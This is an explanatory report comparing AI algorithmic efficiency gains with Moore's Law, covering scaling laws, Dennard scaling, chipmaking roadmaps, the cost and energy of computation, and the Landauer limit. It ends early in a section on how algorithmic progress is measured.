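# Algorithmic progress in AI compared with Moore's Law

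## What the two trends measure and how they can be compared

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore described the trend in 1965, and it has since become the usual benchmark for fast technological improvement. Algorithmic progress in AI, a younger trend, reduces the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, better training methods and, as most studies count it, better data. Both trends make AI cheaper, and people often describe algorithmic progress as a faster version of Moore's Law.

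Hernandez and Brown (2020), at the AI company OpenAI, popularized the comparison in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much computation it takes to train a network to match AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the technique. Their target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. For each of a series of later networks, they counted the floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning individual additions and multiplications, needed to train it to that target. By 2019, reaching the target took 44 times fewer FLOP than in 2012. They noted that Moore's Law would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period.

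The 44-fold and 11-fold gains are separate, so they multiply. The 44 is the reduction in the number of operations needed for training, whatever the speed or price of the chip. In the table that OpenAI published alongside the paper, training AlexNet takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and training EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 record holder, takes about 6 × 10¹⁵. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 passes through the training images where AlexNet needed 90, and about half as many operations per image, which gives 22 × 2 = 44. The 11 is the reduction in the price of each operation. A task that needs 44 times fewer operations, each at an eleventh of the earlier price, becomes nearly 500 times cheaper.

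The 11-fold figure is also a rough estimate. Hernandez and Brown calculated it from a doubling every two years over seven years, assuming that an operation gets cheaper in step with the transistor count, and did not use actual chip prices. Actual training costs can change at a very different rate. In a public contest called DawnBench, the cost of training to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the FLOP needed for that accuracy fell only 10-fold between 2015 and 2019. Training costs also fall when chips and cloud services get cheaper and when engineers keep the chips busier.

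The 44-fold estimate has its own weaknesses. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule by which the later networks adjusted their learning rate (the size of each training step), and this change alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But the measurement also understates progress by starting from AlexNet, which leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this omission is the largest error, because making a new capability possible at all may save far more computation than later refinements do.

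### What Moore predicted

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is about the number of components per circuit at which each component costs least. Putting more components on a piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. The prediction was about economics from the start, and it was based on little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* timeline entry describes a line through five data points.

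Ten years later the yearly doubling had held. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 combined. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this slower rate Moore's Law. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's Law adds that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost".

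The comparison depends heavily on which version of Moore's Law is used. Hernandez and Brown label their 11-fold figure the "original" Moore's Law, but it assumes the two-year doubling from Moore's 1975 revision. At his 1965 rate of doubling every year, seven years would have brought a 128-fold gain, well above the 44-fold gain from algorithms.

Transistor counts also don't directly measure the cost or energy use of the computation an AI developer buys. Density is the number of transistors per unit of area, so a chip's count can rise through higher density or a bigger chip. Cost per operation depends on the chip's price, how many useful operations it performs each second and how long it stays in service. Energy per operation determines the electricity bill and how much heat the cooling system must remove. For a long time, shrinking transistors improved density, cost and energy use together.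 More transistors fit on the same silicon, and, as Moore pointed out in 1965, a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit area, so each operation uses less energy. This energy benefit weakened in the mid-2000s with the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. Since then, a doubling of transistors has no longer implied an equal improvement in cost or energy per operation.

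### How to measure a better algorithm

On the AI side the basic quantity is training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For the common type of language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

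Researchers then need a measure of how good the model is. For AlexNet, they used accuracy on ImageNet. For language models, they usually use loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

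A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data or training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues used the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Even a perfect model cannot anticipate with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93. These constants are useful mainly for illustration. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published values.

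If developers always divide their compute in the best way between model size and data, the law needs only one variable: L = E + a/C^b, the form used in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). Turning it round gives the compute needed for a given loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, do this with the Chinchilla constants and get

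C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Under this formula, a loss of 2.19 takes about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and a loss of 1.94 about 4.4 × 10²³, so halving the distance to the irreducible loss, E, takes about 90 times as much compute. Because the curve is this steep, an algorithm that lowers the loss slightly at a fixed budget is equivalent to a large saving in compute. The steepness also makes estimates near E sensitive to its exact value, which nobody knows precisely. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for their own data and list published values from 1.68 to 2.01. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at very large budgets the formula predicts practically the same loss for every reasonable training plan, so it no longer helps in choosing between them. The formula does not set a minimum on the compute needed to reach a loss above E, since a better algorithm could in principle reach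 the same loss with far fewer operations.

The compute-equivalent gain puts a number on such an improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, but it works for any innovation. Train one model without the innovation using compute C, train another with it using the same C, and note how much better the second performs. Then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to perform as well. The gain is

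CEG = C′ / C

If the new method needs 10²¹ FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 5 × 10²¹, the gain is 5. One can also fix performance and measure how much compute the new method saves, as Hernandez and Brown did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses another measure, the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an innovation as useful overall as five times more compute, because extra compute tends to help on many tasks, while a given trick may help on only a few.

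A single number can describe an algorithm's efficiency gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Such an innovation is scale-dependent, so any figure for its gain should include the training scale.

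Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = CEG × C

If a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP using methods five times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the reference methods would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to the largest AI experiments. Between 2012 and 2018, training compute grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance grew 25-fold, so by their estimate effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They rightly call this part of their paper speculative, since it applies a gain measured on a small image classifier to much larger systems that play games or process language.

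The reference algorithm has to be stated too, because the measured growth rate depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary Transformers the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. The research organisation Epoch AI notes a different weakness, which involves distillation, or training a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation sharply cuts the compute that the small model needs, but it does not let a developer whose largest run was 10²⁵ FLOP use another 10²⁵ FLOP to get a more capable model, as a true increase in effective compute would.

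### Converting between rates

Studies report progress as a total factor, as a factor per year or as a doubling time, and the three are interchangeable. If efficiency improves by a factor F over t years, then

yearly factor = F^(1/t)

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln F

For AlexNet-level training, a 44-fold improvement over seven years is a yearly factor of 44^(1/7) = 1.72, or 72% a year. The doubling time is 7 × ln 2 / ln 44 = 1.28 years, or about 15 months, while Hernandez and Brown give 16. With the lower 30-fold figure it would be 17 months, so a sizeable error in the total changes the doubling time only slightly. Moore's Law, taken as a doubling every two years, is a yearly factor of √2, or 1.41.

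| Trend | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, Moore's 1965 rate | 2.00 | 12 months | 128 |
| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 rate | 1.41 | 24 months | 11 |
| Efficiency of AlexNet-level training | 1.72 | 15 months | 44 |

When two gains multiply, their doubling times combine as 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂, where T is the doubling time of the combined gain. If transistor counts double every 24 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 15.4 months, the cost of a fixed result halves about every 9.4 months. This assumes that the cost per operation halves each time the transistor count doubles.

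### What the analogy depends on

The two trends can be compared because they share common units, but that is a weak reason to expect them to behave alike. The rate of algorithmic progress is also unsettled. The 44-fold figure comes from one task, and Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in translation over three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a wide margin of error.

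The cause of each trend matters more for forecasting. Moore could attribute his trend to bigger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts, and judge how long each would keep contributing. Hernandez and Brown name several innovations that they think mattered, but they did not systematically measure how much each contributed. If most of the gain came from a few large inventions, or from innovations that help only in ever larger training runs, algorithmic progress could slow for reasons that don't apply to chipmaking.

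Cleverness contributed more to the growth of chips up to 1975 than either of the other two factors, and Moore expected it to run out first. Algorithmic progress looks like cleverness almost by definition, which raises the questions of how much of it remains and what would limit it. It also matters whether each further doubling uses up researchers' time, computing power for experiments, or good data, because the scarcest of these will set the pace.

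Finally, the two trends differ in how regular they have proved to be. The line through Moore's five data points held for decades, partly because the industry treated it as a schedule. The AlexNet trend rests on six record-setting models over seven years, and OpenAI left open whether an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's Law exists when it presented the trend.

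## How transistor scaling worked, why it slowed and what physics still allows

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published the rules of Dennard scaling in 1974. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains how these rules affect the heat that each unit of chip area gives off. A transistor is an electrical switch with three contacts, called the source, the drain and the gate. When the voltage on the gate exceeds a threshold, current flows from the source to the drain through a short channel of silicon. A thin insulating layer, the gate oxide, separates the gate from the channel.

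### Dennard scaling step by step

A transistor can be scaled down by dividing all its lengths, including the oxide thickness, and its voltages by the same factor k. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, so the smaller device works like the larger one.

The transistor's area falls by a factor of k², because its length and width each fall by a factor of k. To switch the transistor, the circuit has to charge the gate, which acts as a capacitor. The gate's capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the oxide thickness, which also falls by k, so C falls by k. The charge needed is C times the voltage V, and since V also falls by k, the charge falls by k². The current that delivers the charge falls only by k, so each switch takes 1/k as long and the clock can run k times faster.

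The energy per switch is proportional to CV², so it falls by k³. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses 1/k³ × k = 1/k² as much power. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so power per unit area does not change.

Each generation usually shrank a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k = √2, or about 1.4, which halved its area. Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, runs at 1 GHz and uses 50 watts. A generation later, a chip of the same size would have 200 million transistors, run at 1.4 GHz and still use 50 watts, so it would do 2.8 times as much switching per second.

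Course materials from the University of Notre Dame and NPTEL, an Indian programme of online engineering courses, compare these rules with a second case, in which the dimensions shrink but the voltage stays constant.

| Quantity | Dimensions and voltage ÷ k | One generation | Dimensions ÷ k, voltage fixed | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 1/k² | 0.50 | 1/k² | 0.50 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 1/k² | 0.50 |
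| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.35 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.50 | k | 1.41 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.00 | k³ | 2.83 |

With a fixed voltage, a chip that uses all the extra speed gives off 2.8 times as much heat per unit area after one generation and about 23 times as much after three. Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat per unit area rises by 41% per generation, because each switch uses 0.71 times as much energy but the same area holds twice as many transistors.

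Critchlow, in *MOSFET Scaling*, examines what the scaling rules contributed to three decades of reductions in the energy per switch, which is the product of power and delay. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that the operations whole computers perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

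### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, because heat gives a few electrons in the source enough energy to cross the barrier that keeps the channel closed. At room temperature, raising the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts cuts this leakage by a factor of ten at best. This limit depends only on temperature and the charge of the electron, so making the transistor smaller doesn't change it.

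Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall along with the other voltages. Lowering it by one generation, say from 0.40 to 0.28 volts, multiplies the leakage by about 90. For decades the leakage was so small that designers could ignore such increases. According to figures cited by Ho and colleagues, leakage used about 0.01% as much power as switching when the smallest features were a micrometre wide, and about 10% as much when they were 100 nanometres wide.

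Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage would have made the chip slower, because the current through a switched-on transistor depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Current also leaked through the oxide, which by the early 2000s was only a few atoms thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through.

Rambus, a chip company, dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007, when the threshold and operating voltages could fall no further. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, so Moore's Law continued, but each generation now produced more heat per unit area unless designers limited performance. Some left part of the chip idle at any moment, which engineers call dark silicon, and most stopped raising the clock speed.

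### What replaced Dennard scaling

Chipmakers first responded by putting several processor cores on a chip. Power rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. A core that runs 20% slower at 20% lower voltage uses about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51), so two of them do 1.6 times the work of one core at full speed for about the same power. This helps only if the work can be split up. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits up very well. This is a large part of why graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic units, became the main hardware for AI.

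New transistor shapes reduced leakage. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate around three of its sides, which gives the gate much more control over the current. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with 80 billion of the older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to become the largest use of power by the end of that decade, but it never did.

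Specialised units save energy because many arithmetic circuits can share the same control logic. Lower-precision numbers save more. The simplest circuit for multiplying two n-bit numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so a 16-bit multiplication takes 256 steps and a 4-bit multiplication takes 16. AI developers found that neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, and the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. It adds that developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025, because there is little room to go below 4 bits.

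The last replacement was to make processors bigger. The lithography machine that prints the circuit can expose only about 8 square centimetres at a time, so designers now join several chips in one package and place stacks of memory chips beside them. They have also accepted more heat. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) shows the power rating of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rising from about 230 watts in the early 2010s to 700 for the H100 of 2022, 1,400 for the B300 and 2,300 for the Rubin GPU of 2026. The Rubin figure is less certain than the others, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* traces it to an unofficial source and gives Nvidia's original figure as 1,800 watts.

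The H100 and the Rubin GPU, which came out about four years apart, show how much each of these changes contributed. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and according to NVIDIA the Rubin GPU has 336 billion. That is 4.2 times as many, almost exactly what a doubling every two years would give. But the Rubin GPU consists of two chips, each as large as the lithography machine allows, and the H100 is a single chip of nearly that size. So density only about doubled in the four years, and the second chip supplied the other factor of two. Power per transistor fell by about 22%, where Dennard scaling would have halved it. (The power ratings include the memory, so this comparison is approximate.)

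### The obstacles to further shrinking

The gate loses control of the channel as the channel gets shorter. When the source and drain are very close together, the drain's electric field starts to pull current through the channel even when the gate is set to block it. Manufacturers have responded by surrounding more of the channel with the gate. In the newest transistors, called nanosheet or gate-all-around transistors, the gate covers all four sides. No later design can surround the channel more completely, although engineers can still make the sheets thinner or stack more of them.

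The size of atoms sets another limit. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre wide, and Ho and colleagues collect estimates of the smallest workable gate that range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres. Chipmakers also add small amounts of other elements to give silicon the right electrical properties, and a very small transistor contains only a few of these added atoms. At a concentration of 10¹⁸ per cubic centimetre, a cube of silicon 20 nanometres on a side contains eight on average. One transistor may get five and its neighbour eleven, so the two switch at different voltages.

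Printing such small features requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. ASML has a newer version, High-NA, that prints finer features, but TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all leading AI chips, has put off using it. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* reports that TSMC still gets enough improvement from its existing machines and that the new ones are very expensive. Cost therefore currently limits the use of finer lithography before physics does.

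Wires have benefited much less from shrinking than transistors. A wire's capacitance per unit length barely depends on its thickness, and Ho and colleagues find that it stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Meanwhile, the total length of wiring on a chip has grown to kilometres. A 2004 study attributed about half of the switching power to wires, and Ho and colleagues think the share has probably grown since.

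Moving data in and out of memory takes even more energy. According to figures compiled by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it.

Memory also limits speed. The Rubin GPU can do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, but its memory delivers at most 22 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the chip must do about 800 operations on each number it fetches to run at full speed. A language model writing text for a single user does only about two per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Operators compensate by serving many users at once, but NVIDIA still describes text generation as limited by memory.

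Each new generation of chips needs more expensive factories. According to Rock's Law, an old industry rule, the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three plants in Arizona at more than $65 billion, an average of over $20 billion each. Each generation has also required more research.

### Chip manufacturing in 2026

TSMC's current leading process is N2, which entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and uses the company's first nanosheet transistors. The next step is A16, which IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) describes as a version of N2 that moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, leaving the front free for signals. TSMC says this gives up to 10% more speed or 20% less power, and expects volume production to start around the end of 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*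 that A14, the next full generation, should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Two refinements, A13 and A12, are due in 2029.

The planned gains are modest by historical standards. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reports TSMC's own comparison of A14 with N2P, an improved version of N2. TSMC says A14 will be 14% faster at the same power, or use 23% less power at the same speed, and fit 25% more into the same area. N2 and A14 are two and a half to three years apart. At that pace density doubles every eight or nine years, while under Moore's Law it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8 in the time between N2 and A14. The density of on-chip memory has risen more slowly until now, by 6% and 11% in the last two generations, but TSMC promises 28% for A14.

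A 23% cut in power means 30% more operations per joule, or about 10% a year. TSMC also forecasts a 2.3-fold gain in energy efficiency from N3P, which entered production in late 2024, to A12 in 2029. That is 18% a year, but it includes improvements in circuit design as well as manufacturing.

The names of these processes suggest far smaller transistors than the factories make. "N2" stands for 2 nanometres and "A14" for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. Such names once gave the approximate length of the gate, but they have been only labels for many generations. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's area by its transistor count and find that each transistor takes up the equivalent of a square about 100 nanometres on a side. The 2022 industry roadmap they use projects that the distance between gates will fall from 48 to just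 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if the other dimension shrank as much, density would rise only 1.6-fold in fifteen years, so any further increase would have to come from stacking transistors or arranging them better.

Customers are also paying more for each wafer. IT之家 reports that TSMC's prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027. If they rise by the full 20%, A14's 25% gain in density would cut the cost per transistor by only about 4%, and that assumes an A14 wafer costs no more than an N2 wafer does after the increase, when wafers of a new generation have normally cost more.

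### What a dollar and a joule buy

The fairest hardware counterpart to algorithmic progress is the fall in the dollars or energy needed per operation. The best current measure of the dollar price is Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers 24 AI chips and weights each by quarterly spending on it. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so replacing one 8-bit operation with two 4-bit ones doesn't count as an improvement. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

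The data cover only three years, and growth was uneven. It was 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 2.5-fold growth over two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets, and they value Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin.

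Over a longer period the trend is slower. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a growth rate of 32% a year. This rate suits the AlexNet comparison better than Moore's Law does, because it covers the same years. It implies that the price of an operation fell about 7-fold between 2012 and 2019, whereas Hernandez and Brown assumed 11-fold. Combined with the 44-fold algorithmic gain, the 7-fold fall makes training to AlexNet's level about 300 times cheaper, compared with nearly 500 times on their assumption.

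Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that operations per joule double about every two years. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs about three times as many operations per joule as the A100 of 2020, which works out to about 32% a year. So 40% may be somewhat high for recent chips.

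Whichever figure is right, the new manufacturing processes on TSMC's roadmap can't sustain it alone, because they add only about 10% a year. The rest has to come from chip design and number formats. Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, which at 2,300 watts is 1.7 × 10¹² per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. Energy efficiency at 16 bits therefore rose by about 23% in four years, or 5% a year. At 8 bits it rose about 2.7-fold, if the H100 follows Epoch AI's rule and does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second. If each chip uses its narrowest format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for Rubin, the gain is more than fivefold. Nvidia put its effort into the narrower formats that AI developers now use, but it can't narrow them many more times.

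Peak operations per second can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index for agents accounts for memory and the links between chips, which had been the tighter constraint.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. Consider a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state then remains possible, and the entropy of the cell drops to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T this requires heat of at least

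E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules and E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ for kT ln 2, which is really the value of kT. The difference is too small to affect their result.)

Converting this to operations per joule requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. An 8-bit operation takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses about 8 bits if the circuit discards its inputs and wastes nothing else. If it erases ten, each operation takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which allows 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The Rubin GPU does 7.6 × 10¹² operations per joule at 8-bit precision, so the limit is about 4.6 million times higher, or 22 doublings.

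The assumed ten erasures per operation is close to the minimum. A real multiplier passes its data through dozens of small gates, and most of them discard information. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the limit would be 100 times lower, leaving between 15 and 16 doublings.

### How close ordinary chips can get

Ho and colleagues wanted a more realistic ceiling, one for CMOS, the standard technology of digital chips. They considered 4-bit operations, as the cheapest that AI can plausibly use, and added up two costs:

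energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

A transistor cannot work reliably at the Landauer limit, because heat would keep flipping it at random. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). A chip with 10¹¹ transistors that each switch 10⁹ times a second has 10²⁰ chances of an error every second. It needs a barrier of about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, just to keep errors down to one a second. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

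To estimate the number of switches, they started from a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle, which gives 30 switches. Real chips have much more circuitry for control, about ten times the minimum in their estimate for the H100, so they set the upper end at 3,000.

They assumed one wire per switch, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long depending on how far transistors can still shrink. They took the wire's capacitance per metre to be between a tenth of today's value and today's value, and the voltage to be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Switching is theoretically possible at 0.036 volts, but they judged that correcting the resulting errors would use up whatever energy the lower voltage saved. They left out leakage because they estimated that it was negligible in nearly every case.

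At the geometric midpoint of every range, switching and wiring each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and averaged the results. Their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a high value for either switching or wiring is enough to make the total energy per operation high. The standard deviation is a factor of five in each direction.

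To compare this 4-bit ceiling with the H100's efficiency in 16-bit operations, they divided it by 16, because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits. The result, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, was 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings.

The table repeats the comparison for the Rubin GPU at 2,300 watts. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year.

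| Ceiling | Operations per joule | Rubin GPU | Remaining factor | Doublings | Years at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170 | 7.4 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150 | 7.3 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Landauer, 8-bit, ten erasures | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 4.6 million | 22 | 46 |

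The 4-bit row leaves the most room because the Rubin GPU does only twice as many 4-bit as 8-bit operations, whereas the square rule would give four times as many. If the chip draws 1,800 watts at the same speed, each remaining factor is about a fifth smaller. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the ceiling, which is more than two doublings either way, or about five years at the current pace. I would put more weight on the range of roughly five to ten doublings than on any single row.

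The ceiling on energy efficiency eventually limits how much computation a dollar can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so chips could get much cheaper before power became the main expense. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, enough for a chip at the ceiling to do about 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit operations. Even if the hardware were free, a dollar could not buy more operations than that unless electricity got cheaper.

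### Why reversible computing could escape the limit

The estimate by Ho and colleagues excludes several technologies, including analogue computing, light-based connections and chips that compute in memory. The most important exclusion is reversible computing, because it could in principle get past the Landauer limit as well.

Landauer's argument applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. The gate erases nothing, so Landauer's principle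 sets no minimum on the heat it gives off.

A long calculation built this way fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate energy again. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that the computer can avoid this by copying out the final answer and then running the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values.

The circuits also have to recover the energy stored in their wires and gates, which today's chips turn into heat each time they switch. Charging a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V through a resistance R wastes ½CV², but charging it gradually, over a time t much longer than the circuit's natural delay RC, wastes only about (RC/t) × CV². If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the abrupt one, and slower charging reduces it further.

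Reversible computing saves electricity but needs more hardware, because its circuits are slower and running calculations backwards adds operations. While the chip costs ten times as much as the power it uses, the savings don't justify the extra hardware. They would do so only if chips became much cheaper relative to electricity. Ho and colleagues add that CMOS circuits would need substantial redesign, since signals would have to arrive at each gate in sync.

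## How fast AI algorithms have improved

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by retraining old and new image networks to the same accuracy. Doing this with today's largest language models would cost far too much, so researchers usually work from models that developers have already trained. According to Epoch AI, they need to know how much compute was used to train each model, how capable it is and when it came out. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track how much compute models need to reach it. Others fit a formula that links capability, compute and time.

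### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed capability

In the first method, researchers find the earliest model that reached a chosen level of capability, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these records gives the rate of progress. If the first model took 10²⁴ FLOP and the record two years later was 10²³, the compute needed fell tenfold, or 3.2-fold a year.

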